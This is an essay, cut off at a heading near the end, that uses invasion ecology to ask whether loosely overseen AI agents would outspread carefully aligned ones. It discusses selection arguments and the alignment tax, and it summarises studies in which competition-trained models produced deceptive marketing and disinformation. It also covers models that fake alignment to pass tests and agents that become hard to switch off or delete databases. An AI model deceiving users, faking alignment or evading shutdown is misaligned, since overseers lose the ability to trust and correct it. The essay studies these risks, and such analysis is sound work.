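# Could Cheap, Loosely Overseen AI Agents Outcompete Carefully Aligned Ones? Evidence from Biological Invasions

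## What is being compared, and how biologists describe an invasion

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks over many steps. Depending on its tools, it can search the web, write and run code, send email or buy things. Some agents use models that stay on their developer's servers, while others use open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, modify and run. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open-weight models, hosts more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's latest figures. Model hubs, hosting services, agent software and users together form an open deployment ecosystem, in which agents can spread without a single gatekeeper's approval.

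Many agents in this ecosystem are loosely overseen, meaning they run with little monitoring, few permission limits and no reliable way for an outsider to stop them. Would such agents spread faster than carefully aligned ones? Ecologists have studied a similar question about plants and animals for decades: which newcomers to a habitat spread, which die out, and how long people have to act. They also have records of how thousands of introductions turned out, which nobody yet has for AI agents. But before we can apply their findings here, we need to distinguish "cheap", "open", "unaligned" and "unwatched", which people tend to treat as one property.

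### Price, openness, alignment and oversight

Developers usually quote a model's price per million output tokens (a token is a chunk of text, often shorter than a word). GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, lists at $4.40, and Claude Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, lists at $50. Some closed models are priced close to GLM-5.2, though. Anthropic's own prices run from $5 for its small Haiku 4.5 to $50 at the top, according to 龙's article on companies' AI spending, *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. The gap at the top of the range also depends on which models are compared. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model at 60% of the closed leader's price.

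Openness here means only that people can download the weights. (Mozilla uses the word the same way, and found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires.) Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them, and anyone with some skill can produce a safeguard-stripped variant, a modified copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. Releasing the weights does not itself make the original model behave badly.

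Alignment is how far a model's own behaviour follows its developers' and users' legitimate intentions and avoids harm. Oversight means monitoring an agent, limiting its permissions and being able to stop it, and whoever runs or hosts the agent provides it. Copying a model also copies its alignment, which lasts until someone retrains the model, but doesn't copy the operator's oversight. Alignment and oversight can therefore vary independently, as these invented cases show.

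| | Close oversight | Loose oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-aligned model** | A company's coding assistant that asks before deleting files, with staff reading its logs | The same assistant on a hobbyist's laptop, every permission switched on and nobody watching |
| **Poorly aligned model** | A safeguard-stripped variant that researchers study on a machine cut off from the internet | A safeguard-stripped variant on a rented server, working through tasks that nobody checks |

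"Loosely overseen agents" are a column of this table and "carefully aligned agents" are a row, so the two groups overlap, and the hobbyist's laptop belongs to both. It is clearer to compare the bottom right-hand cell with the top left-hand one. Evidence about cheap models or open models bears on that comparison only if such models end up in the bottom right-hand cell more often than others, and that needs its own evidence.

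### What spreads, and how to count it

Three things can spread, and they spread separately. The first is a model's weights, the file of its parameters. The second is agent software, which connects a model to tools and memory. The third is running copies, the agents at work at a given moment.

Weights are the easiest to count, since Hugging Face logs downloads and uploaders often record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used those records to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. One tree begins with an IBM model that had eighteen direct descendants, of which five were fine-tunes (versions with further training) and the rest were quantizations (compressed versions that need less memory). Only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own, but through them the family reached 147 members over five generations.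 The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off.

If one leaves out merged models, each descendant has a single parent, as in asexual reproduction. The likeness breaks down at inheritance. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, because developers make changes quickly and in the same direction. (The "genes" in this study are the labels and descriptions attached to each model: licence, language, task and so on. The study tracks how those descriptions drift over generations, and leaves open whether the models' conduct drifts with them.)

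Counting only original model releases would miss many downloads, because people also download derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 21% of Hugging Face downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to models with continued pretraining and 4% to quantizations.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many copies of a model are running, though. Automated test systems download the same small model repeatedly, while a company can download a model once, store it on its own servers and run it for thousands of customers. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the open-model ecosystem, lists both problems but found the same trends in the available usage data as in the downloads. This suggests that downloads are a reasonable guide to which model families are popular, but it doesn't establish how many agents are running.

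Agent software is counted separately, in installations, and can spread independently of any particular model. Axios' *The bot population bomb* describes OpenClaw, which runs on users' own computers and can call on ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. A loosely overseen agent may well be using a closed and carefully aligned model. Software can also supply oversight. For example, Gas Town, a system by the programmer Steve Yegge, organises dozens of coding agents to monitor one another's work.

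No public register lists running copies. The investor Rohit Krishnan, quoted by Axios, expects a trillion agents "very quickly" once people use them in earnest. That is a guess about copies, which could all run from a few dozen sets of weights. A copy stops when someone stops paying for its hardware, but the weights file remains on disk and can be used to start new copies a year later.

### Three meanings of "outcompete"

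Suppose a million agents are at work, 100,000 of them loosely overseen, and some years later there are 100 million, 2 million of them loosely overseen. Have the loosely overseen agents outcompeted the others?

Whether the cheap agents outcompeted the others in this example depends on the definition. If outcompeting means taking a larger share of use, they did not, because their share fell from 10% to 2%. If it means reducing the number of rivals, they also did not, because the other agents grew from 900,000 to 98 million. But if it means growing in number, whether or not rivals decline, they did, because there are now twenty times as many of them as at the start.

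Ecologists run into the same ambiguity, and Hui, Pyšek and Richardson (2023), in *Disentangling the relationships among abundance, invasiveness and invasibility in trait space*, offer a tidy way out. They write the growth of a newcomer's population as

ṅ = γ + n · f, where f = r + Σ αᵢnᵢ

Here n is the size of the newcomer's population, ṅ is its rate of change, and γ is the rate at which new individuals arrive from outside. The growth rate per individual, f, has two parts. The first, r, is how well the newcomer does in the physical environment. The second is a sum over the resident species, where nᵢ is the abundance of each resident and αᵢ is the effect that one of its members has on the newcomer (negative if it competes, positive if it helps). Invasiveness is the value of f while the newcomer is still rare. If f is above zero, the newcomer can increase on its own.

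A species can meet that condition without any resident declining. For example, Hui and colleagues describe "opportunity niches", combinations of traits for which f is positive because the residents leave something unused. Invasiveness also differs from abundance, since a rare species may be growing fast while a common one may have stopped growing. And a steady rate of arrivals, γ, can sustain a population whose f is negative, but the population shrinks once arrivals stop. An AI model that people use only because its developer keeps promoting it is in roughly that position.

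Growth without displacement can be worrying even if the share stays small, because some harms depend on how many dangerous agents there are and hardly at all on how many safe ones there are. Suppose each loosely overseen agent in the example has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the rest. With 100,000 such agents, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 10%. With 2 million, it is about 86%, even though their share fell by four fifths over the same period.

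The independence assumption probably overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year, because copies of the same weights have the same flaws and their failures would tend to cluster. Clustering also makes a year with many catastrophes more likely. The ratio between the two groups might matter after all, since the 98 million other agents might spend part of their time catching and repairing what the 2 million do. That seems right for spam or ordinary break-ins, where a defender can block most attempts and clean up after the rest, but it helps much less where one success is enough to cause a catastrophe.

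Biologists have also had to separate spread from damage. A single fox that got onto Garden Island, off Western Australia, did harm there without founding a population.

### The stages of an invasion

*A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*, a 2011 paper by Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, has given the field much of its shared vocabulary. Before then, botanists mostly described an invasion as a series of barriers, and zoologists as a series of stages. The paper combined the two into four stages (transport, introduction, establishment and spread), each with barriers that a population must cross. The *invasion stages* glossary entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental science panel on biodiversity, lists the same four.

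Japanese knotweed went through all four stages. *The introduction of Japanese knotweed, Reynoutria japonica, into North America* (Del Tredici, 2017) describes the plant's early history. Someone sent it from China to England around 1825, but it died before anyone could pass it on. Philipp von Siebold, a Bavarian doctor who had worked for the Dutch government in Japan, successfully brought it to Leiden in the early 1840s. The species had then crossed the geographic barrier, which completed the transport stage.

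Von Siebold's nursery introduced Japanese knotweed as a commercial plant. In 1848 it asked 500 francs for a mother plant with 25 young ones. By 1856 a hundred plants cost 25 francs, so the price per plant had fallen about eightyfold. His catalogue twice called the plant "inextirpable", or impossible to root out, as a selling point. He sent an unsolicited specimen to Kew Gardens in 1850, and the plant became popular with British gardeners. In 1874 the garden writer William Robinson still praised its beauty, but he warned that one plant could cover half an acre within a few years.

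The knotweed was in cultivation all this time. Botanists first found it growing wild in Britain in 1886, at Maesteg in south Wales, according to The Conversation's *We’ve found the best way to control Japanese knotweed*. Establishment means that a population sustains itself without further introductions. Knotweed did this without seed: virtually all of the plants in England belong to one female clone, which grows from underground stems. Britain has about one genetic individual but an enormous number of shoots, much as an AI model's weights can have many running copies. The plant then spread, and by 2018 it had turned up in more than 70% of the ten-kilometre squares that British botanists use for mapping, and controlling it cost around £170 million a year.

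A released model can pass through similar stages, though people do nearly all of the carrying and copying.

| Stage | Barriers for a species | Counterpart for a released model |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Geography | The weights leave the developer, through publication or theft |
| Introduction | Captivity or cultivation | People try the model out in tests and sandboxes, and some then give it real work outside them |
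| Establishment | Survival, reproduction | Someone keeps paying for hardware, and new users and derivatives replace those that drop away, without further pushing by the developer |
| Spread | Dispersal, environment | The model reaches other hosts, trades and countries, with different hardware, rules and rivals |

Blackburn and colleagues distinguish captivity, where keepers take explicit measures to contain an organism, from cultivation, where such measures are "limited at best". A closed model behind its developer's interface is in something like captivity, however many people use it. An open-weight release is much closer to cultivation, as in von Siebold's nursery.

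A species can also be at different stages in different places. Budgerigars that escape from cages in Britain soon die. On the island of Tresco, in the Isles of Scilly, a free-flying flock bred from 1972 to 1975. It never counted as established, because it apparently bred only with food and shelter from people. In Florida the birds spread widely and then declined, for unknown reasons. An AI agent that runs only as long as somebody pays for its hosting is much like the Tresco flock.

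Most introduced species do not establish themselves in the wild. *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders* (Schmidt and Drake, 2011) covers 7,866 ornamental plant species that people grew in Hawaii between 1840 and 1999. Of these, 420 (5.3%) established themselves in the wild, 141 (1.8%) became weeds, and the state listed 39 (0.5%) as noxious. The rates are low partly because many of the species had not been in Hawaii long. Among the 815 species that had been there for more than eighty years, 31% had established and 11% were weeds.

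According to an old rule of thumb, the "tens rule", about a tenth of established newcomers become invasive. Will Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley tested it on more than 12,000 plant species, counting a species as invasive if it did damage, and found that the worldwide figure is closer to a fifth. NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary from their research centre, gives a range from 7.2% on some continental mainlands to 33% on tropical islands. Even on those islands, most established species do no recorded harm. These percentages also exclude every species that failed to establish.

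Downloads of released models are lopsided in the same way. By July 2026, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 total downloads, and 1.5% of the models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the company's summer report. A safeguard-stripped variant picked at random will most likely get few downloads. But 1.5% of 2.96 million models is still about 44,000, far more than the 39 noxious weeds in Hawaii.

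Some people expect loosely overseen AI agents to spread faster, some expect carefully aligned ones to keep their place, and others think people and institutions decide which agents spread. The three groups disagree about five things: which traits predict a successful invader, whether cheap and safeguard-stripped models are gaining users, whether agents could multiply without anyone adopting them, how much warning people would have, and when they could still reverse the spread.

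## The view that loosely overseen agents would spread faster

People who expect loosely overseen agents to spread faster usually argue from natural selection. If agents differ, new agents resemble the ones they came from, and people copy some kinds more than others, the kinds copied more will make up a growing share of all agents, even if nobody intends or notices it.

### The argument from selection

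Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety set out an early version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He took the three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin and named them variation, retention and differential fitness. AI systems vary because companies adapt the same model to different jobs and give it different rules. They retain features because developers copy and fine-tune earlier models, and even developers who start from scratch reuse designs and training data that worked before. Some systems also spread more than others. Laufer and colleagues' family trees of Hugging Face models show retention and very unequal copying, at least for model weights.

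So far nothing in the argument favours bad behaviour. Hendrycks gets there by way of constraints. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do whatever the first can and has some further options. It may rarely use them, but it will do better whenever breaking the law pays and goes undetected. Oversight weakens for a duller reason. People check an agent's work carefully at first, months go by without a correction, and they stop checking because it takes time. Or take two agents, one easy to switch off and the other entangled with a firm's daily business. When the firm cuts back, it will probably drop the first. After many such decisions most of the surviving agents are hard to switch off, though nobody set out to build them that way. (Hendrycks calls the resulting behaviour "selfishness", but means only that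 it spreads the agent at others' expense, with or without any intention.)

The argument about extra options is weaker than it looks because current agents make mistakes. Extra options can't hurt an agent that always chooses well, but a current agent with permission to delete a company's database will occasionally delete it by mistake.

Hendrycks also leans on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. In the version that Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives, it reads

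Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ xˢ(z′ − z)

Here z is the trait, z̄ is its average, f is the rate at which a type multiplies and f̄ is the average rate. The first term is the effect of selection. The second covers changes made during copying, where xˢ is each type's share after selection and z′ is the trait's expected value among that type's offspring. If z is 1 for a loosely overseen agent and 0 for any other, z̄ is the loosely overseen share. If that share is 20% and loosely overseen agents multiply 10% faster than the rest, the first term adds 1.6 percentage points. But if operators then bring 8% of the loosely overseen agents under proper supervision, the second term subtracts 1.7 points, and the share ends slightly lower than it began. Lewontin's conditions therefore guarantee that selection happens, but not that it outweighs the changes people make to the agents.

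In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of selection. The first is training, which adjusts a single model step by step and which they compare to the development of one organism. In the second, developers, consumers and regulators choose which models to use, copy or ban, and these choices resemble the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. They expect agents that act autonomously and adapt while in use to have a competitive advantage over agents with humans in the loop. They also worry about contests in which only relative success counts, because an agent can then benefit from harming its rivals.

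They illustrate this with an experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had populations of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents play a repeated game that pitted individual gain against the common good. Later generations could inherit the strategies of successful players. The Claude populations kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and the Gemini populations often fell below 60%. Selection reduced cooperation among the GPT-4 agents but hardly affected it among the Claude agents, so the outcome depended heavily on the dispositions that developers had already trained into the models.

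### Where the advantage would come from

The largest supposed advantage of loosely overseen agents is the saving on monitoring and human approval. Suppose a coding agent can finish a job in ten minutes by taking forty actions of fifteen seconds each. If a person must approve five of those actions and takes six minutes to respond each time, the job takes forty minutes. If each approval also uses a minute of an employee's time at $60 an hour, oversight costs $5, while the model itself might cost $1. These figures are invented, but they show why cheaper models increase the pressure to loosen oversight. As the model's price falls, the human reviewer accounts for a larger share of the bill. Automated monitoring would narrow the gap, since using a second model to review logs costs much less than paying an employee to do it.

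Speed decides who wins where the first to act takes everything, as in some kinds of trading. An agent that waits ten seconds for permission there would gain nothing by taking part. In most office work, a delay is a disadvantage but not a decisive one. A customer who wants a report by Friday won't care whether the agent finished it on Tuesday or Wednesday.

A model that refuses less attracts both people with legitimate requests that a cautious model wrongly turns down and people who want something harmful. Developers of aligned models can win back the first group by reducing mistaken refusals. A variant stripped of its safeguards faces almost no competition for the second group, even if it is worse at everything else, so it can grow in what Hui and colleagues would call an "opportunity niche" without taking users from aligned models.

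Easy copying, the advantage people mention most, supports this view less than they suppose. Hendrycks observes that an AI can copy itself perfectly and that its designers or the AI itself could change its code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. But a carefully aligned open-weight model is just as easy to copy as a dangerous one, so easy copying speeds up the whole contest without favouring either side. Modification does favour loosely overseen agents, because an operator who tests every change for safety makes fewer changes in a month than one who doesn't.

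Only one of these advantages, refusing less often, comes from the model's alignment. The others come from how someone runs the model, so the well-aligned assistant on the hobbyist's laptop has them too. An ecologist might compare the loss of monitoring to enemy release, the hypothesis that invaders thrive because they have left behind their predators, parasites and diseases.

### Measuring the alignment tax

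The capability, money or time that people give up to make a system safe is often called the alignment tax, or safety tax. Definitions differ on whether such a tax must exist. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a phenomenon in which safety training will "inevitably sacrifice" general performance. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead defines it as the size of any drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, so there is no tax if the score stays the same or rises. The second definition is more useful here because it allows us to test whether a tax exists.

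The measurements are mixed, sometimes even for the same model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) compared two small open-weight models at a low and a high setting of an adjustable alignment method. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 69.3 |
| General knowledge in Chinese (CMMLU) | 47.6 → 48.0 | 81.8 → 80.5 |
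| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 65.5 |
| Resisting common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 → 61.1 | 56.4 → 61.1 |

Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost 17 points, a large drop. Llama's fell by about two, and its general knowledge score did not fall. Both models became better at avoiding falsehoods.

Some of the tax seems to come from clumsy training. Developers often teach a model to be safe with examples written by another model or a person, in a style unlike the model's own. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote such examples to match the model under training. Compared with ordinary training, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% when the examples came from one safety dataset and by 21.2% when they came from another, while the model stayed as safe. The loss of reasoning ability also grew with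 the mismatch between the examples and the model. The 2025 survey found that earlier remedies still left a slight drawback, but the 2026 survey *EvalSafetyGap* concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, offers similar evidence. The three safest were all open-weight reasoning models, two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the paper attributes their safety to their ability to reason and reflect. But it also warns that distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, may systematically weaken safety. Developers often use distillation to make a small, cheap model from a large one, so some cheap models may be less aligned than the larger models they came from, even if nobody removed a safeguard.

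These studies measure only the capability tax, by testing versions of a model on exam questions. The scores don't account for the money spent on reviewers or the time lost to delays. Even if a developer eliminated the capability tax, customers could still have a strong reason to switch off the approval prompts. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean slower growth, since a customer-service agent may never need the mathematical ability that Qwen lost.

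### How a small advantage compounds

Let R be the ratio of loosely overseen agents to aligned ones (taking these for the moment as separate groups). If each group multiplies by a fixed factor every month, g for the loosely overseen and h for the aligned, then after t months

R(t) = R(0) × (g/h)ᵗ

If loosely overseen agents start at 1% of the population, their ratio to the other agents is 1 to 99, and they reach half the population when that ratio gets to 1. With a 10% monthly advantage (g/h = 1.1), this takes ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 months. It takes about 17.5 months with a 30% advantage and more than nineteen years with a 2% advantage. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, prove that when growth varies at random, the expected time to overtake is at least the logarithm of the initial disadvantage divided by the difference in average growth rates.

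The 10% case looks harmless for a long time. The loosely overseen agents' share is 3% after one year, 9% after two and 24% after three. Their share can grow this way even if the number of aligned agents is also rising. If the aligned agents grow by 5% a month and the loosely overseen ones by 15.5%, the aligned population is ten times its starting size after 48 months but makes up only half of the total.

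Nobody has measured the advantage, though, and there is no reason to expect it to stay constant for four years. Developers of aligned agents would copy whatever made the loosely overseen ones popular, and demand in a niche such as harmful requests is limited.

Failures can also turn this advantage into a disadvantage. Suppose loosely overseen agents gain 10% a month on their rivals through speed and price, but some of their operators give up on them after a leak, a lawsuit or a deleted database. If 9.1% of operators give up each month, the advantage is gone. At 15%, the ratio of loosely overseen agents to their rivals shrinks by 6.5% a month, and the initial 1% share falls to about 0.04% over the same 48 months.

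Rare failures that strike many agents at once are easier to overlook. Because growth compounds, one very bad month can cancel many good ones. If the ratio of loosely overseen agents to carefully aligned ones grows by 10% a month for two years, it increases almost tenfold. If a flaw in a shared model then disables 95% of the loosely overseen agents, the ratio falls to about half its starting value. If this happens every two years, the loosely overseen agents eventually die out, even though the arithmetic mean of the monthly changes favours them.

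Lo and Zhao build their model on this effect. In the model, an aligned AI uses part of its resources to serve people and so leaves fewer copies, while a "self-directed" one uses everything for copying. If alignment reduces copying by 5% in each generation and brings no benefit, the ratio of aligned to self-directed AIs falls to about 8% of its starting value (0.95⁵⁰) after fifty generations. Lo and Zhao then add failures that hit every copy of a lineage together, after which people restore the copies that have served them. With a 5% chance of such a failure per generation and a 10% reduction in copying from alignment, the lineage that grows fastest acts in an aligned way half the time, and a wholly self-directed lineage disappears at the first failure. This result assumes that people can tell which AIs helped them and that the AIs cannot restore themselves.

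A companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), describes copies of an agent that all face the same choice between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations the environment rewards only the copies that finished the task, and in 20% only those that followed the rule. An agent that always chooses the task has the best odds in any one generation, but its whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. If the environment only ever rewards finished tasks, the same agent does better than every alternative. The case that loosely overseen agents would spread faster is therefore strongest in markets where customers rarely reward good conduct or punish bad conduct.

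### What competition did to two small models

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when an audience does the choosing. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win customers, votes and attention. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each text, twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, read two versions and chose one.

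El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. The first method took the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and trained the model to produce similar reasoning and messages. The second also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version. GPT-4o then compared new messages with the original facts and flagged harmful ones, and El and Zou had people check its accuracy.

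Competition increased harmful content in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. After training, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of contests against the untrained model's, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the original listing didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing that killed at least 78 people gave the number as 80.

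The paper's best-known figures, which appear in its abstract, combine results from different training methods and models. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but one training method raised sales by 6.3 points and deception by 5.7%, while another raised sales by 5.9 points and deception by 14.0%. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%. For the elections task, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

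It is also unclear how much deception helped the models win. Under the first method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by more than half, but its sales rose by only 0.08 points. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Training on persuasive text may make a model careless about facts whether or not carelessness helps it win. Training on versions picked at random would help to show whether deception increased because it worked or as a side effect of training.

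Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the persuasiveness carried over from the simulated audience. But this test covered one model and one task, and the readers only chose between texts. They could not receive the wrong watch case, return it and buy elsewhere next time. The experiment supports a limited version of the selection argument: audiences that judge only what they can see sometimes teach a model, through their choices, to behave in ways they never asked for.

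### Whether selection among products favours bad behaviour

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make the main objection to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that pet dogs do too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and this ruthless competition made many breeds meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks's conclusion about selfish AIs holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what gets to reproduce. As long as people decide which AI systems to develop, approve and sell, they argue, AI is being domesticated, and what evolves depends on what the breeders want. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that selection for usefulness should produce sycophants, which flatter their users and have no urge to dominate them.

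This is a good objection to the claim that AIs will evolve a hunger for power. It does less damage to the claim that loosely overseen agents would spread faster, which needs no hunger for power at all. A perfectly docile agent with every permission switched on is still loosely overseen, and its owner may have picked it for exactly that reason. (Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have also bred dogs to fight and an army may want lethal machines.)

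Breeders can also select only for what they notice. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which is awkward for their own case. Harris shows mathematically that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's reproductive success beyond what its real ability provides, selection will increase both the ability and the deception. Boudry and Friederich reply that designers would have to miss a gradual build-up of deceit for many generations, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. One possible reason is that developers now rely heavily on automated benchmarks to decide which models to release, as *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) observes. A disposition that the benchmarks miss can then pass from model to model.

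Harsher penalties don't necessarily help. In an example from Lo and Zhao, real alignment reduces an AI's copying by 10%, faking it reduces copying by 15%, and the people who test for alignment are wrong one time in ten. If they impose a 10% cut in copying on systems that fail, the openly self-directed type still grows fastest. With a 30% cut, the truly aligned type grows fastest. But with a 90% cut, the fakers do, because they always pass, whereas aligned systems sometimes fail by mistake and then lose nearly all their copying.

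Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed for resources. In a 2026 paper (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry responds to that paper in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), maintaining that everything depends on the selection pressures and who controls reproduction.

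The open deployment ecosystem falls between the two. Each operator chooses agents on purpose, as a breeder does, but no one chooses the resulting mix, and some operators don't bear the consequences of their own mistakes. A company has strong reason to buy a more careful agent if its current one deletes the company's own database, but much less reason if the agent floods strangers with spam.

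## The view that carefully aligned agents would keep their place

People who expect carefully aligned agents to keep their place think that most buyers, like the company that lost its own database, suffer the harm from their agents' mistakes themselves. An agent that can spend money, change code or read private files can do a lot of damage in a few minutes, so buyers have a reason to pay more for one that reliably follows instructions.

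### Trust as a competitive trait

Suppose two agents are equally good at bookkeeping. A firm trusts one to pay invoices, but lets the other only draft payments for a clerk to approve. The trusted agent also saves the clerk's time, so it is worth more to the firm. Reliability works like an extra ability because people will give a reliable agent a wider range of jobs. It also weakens the argument from speed, since an agent that rarely makes mistakes needs fewer approvals.

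Developers advertise alignment as a reason to trust their agents with work. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as the company's best-aligned model and tells customers that they can therefore delegate to it with more confidence. The suggested jobs include updating customer records and organising calendars, which require access to other people's data. An advertisement is weak evidence of what customers want, but OpenAI presumably wouldn't feature alignment so prominently if it thought they were indifferent to it.

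Agents already in use have a further advantage. A company that has connected an agent to its files, trained its staff and satisfied its security department would have to repeat that work for a newcomer, and a saving of a few dollars a day may not justify it. (An ecologist might compare this to biotic resistance, the hypothesis that established residents slow or stop newcomers by competing with or attacking them.)

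But trust helps preserve a model's alignment much more than it helps preserve oversight, since people tend to stop checking an agent they trust. Carefully aligned models could therefore keep their entire market while the number of loosely overseen agents rose sharply.

### How failures become costs

If an agent emails a patient's medical file to a stranger, the patient will seek compensation from the clinic that runs the agent, since the agent owns nothing. The clinic may then blame the developer. Governments have also begun to sue developers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). California followed in November with a suit concerning 80 loss-of-control incidents (mentioned in Linford, *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, 2026).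 Neither suit targets a business for deploying an agent, so the two are better evidence of pressure on developers than on deployers. Liability bills could increase the pressure on both.

Insurance turns a rare, large loss into a regular bill. Suppose a firm's agents have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing $10 million of damage. An insurer that covers the whole loss must charge at least $10,000 a year to break even. If logs and permission limits reduce the chance to one in five thousand, the break-even premium falls to $2,000. The careful firm saves $8,000 a year in premiums, even in years when nothing goes wrong. This works only if insurers can distinguish careful firms from careless ones, which is difficult while they have few past claims to learn from.

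Procurement rules can have a similar effect. A hospital or bank might require its suppliers to log what their agents do, and a supplier that didn't would lose the contract. But a large buyer can also use its purchasing power against safeguards. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, effectively blacklisting it. According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said this was because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to remove safeguards from the company's model.

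A good reputation attracts staff as well as customers. The State of AI, a news site, describes talk of existential risk as "product differentiation" for Anthropic, and cites Coxon, an employee who joined because of the company's reputation for safety. Coxon thought the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors moved ahead.

### When the cheap agent costs more

The expected cost of giving a task to an agent is

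C = p + q × D

where p is the price of running the agent, q is the probability that it fails, and D is the damage that a failure does to the buyer.

For a real price at the expensive end, O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, gives an average of $26.54 per task for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of demanding benchmarks. Suppose that it fails on 1% of tasks, and that a cheap agent costs $2 and fails on 5%. (The cheap agent's price, both failure rates and the damages below are invented.)

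| Task | Damage from a failure | Expected cost, cheap agent | Expected cost, expensive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a routine email | $20 | $3.00 | $26.74 |
| Correcting a customer's order | $600 | $32.00 | $32.54 |
| Changing code that takes payments | $20,000 | $1,002.00 | $226.54 |

The cheap agent is the better choice for the email but a much worse one for the payment code. The two agents have the same total expected cost when the difference in price equals the difference in expected damage, at D = 24.54 / 0.04, or about $614.

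This threshold falls as AI gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year. If both agents' prices fell by that much, the gap between them would shrink to $1.89 and the threshold to about $47, while a mistake in the payment code would still cost $20,000. The expensive agent would then be the better choice for many more tasks. But if both failure rates also fell tenfold, the threshold would rise to about $472.

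The same calculation applies to oversight. Suppose that $5 of an employee's time spent on approvals reduces an agent's failure rate from 5% to 1%. The approvals are worth paying for if a failure would cost more than $125. A cheaper model doesn't change that threshold, although it does make the reviewer a larger share of the total cost, as people who expect loosely overseen agents to win point out.

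Some failures only waste the time of whoever checks the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures how often agents complete freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. Claude Fable 5 managed 15.8% of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 managed 8.3%. Suppose an attempt costs $20 with an agent as good as Fable 5 and $5 with one as good as Opus 4.8, and that checking each result takes half an hour of an employee's time at $60 an hour. The better agent would then cost $316 per acceptable result and the cheaper one $422, because someone has to check more failures for each success. Without the cost of checking, the figures would be $127 and $60.

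### What buyers paid for in 2026

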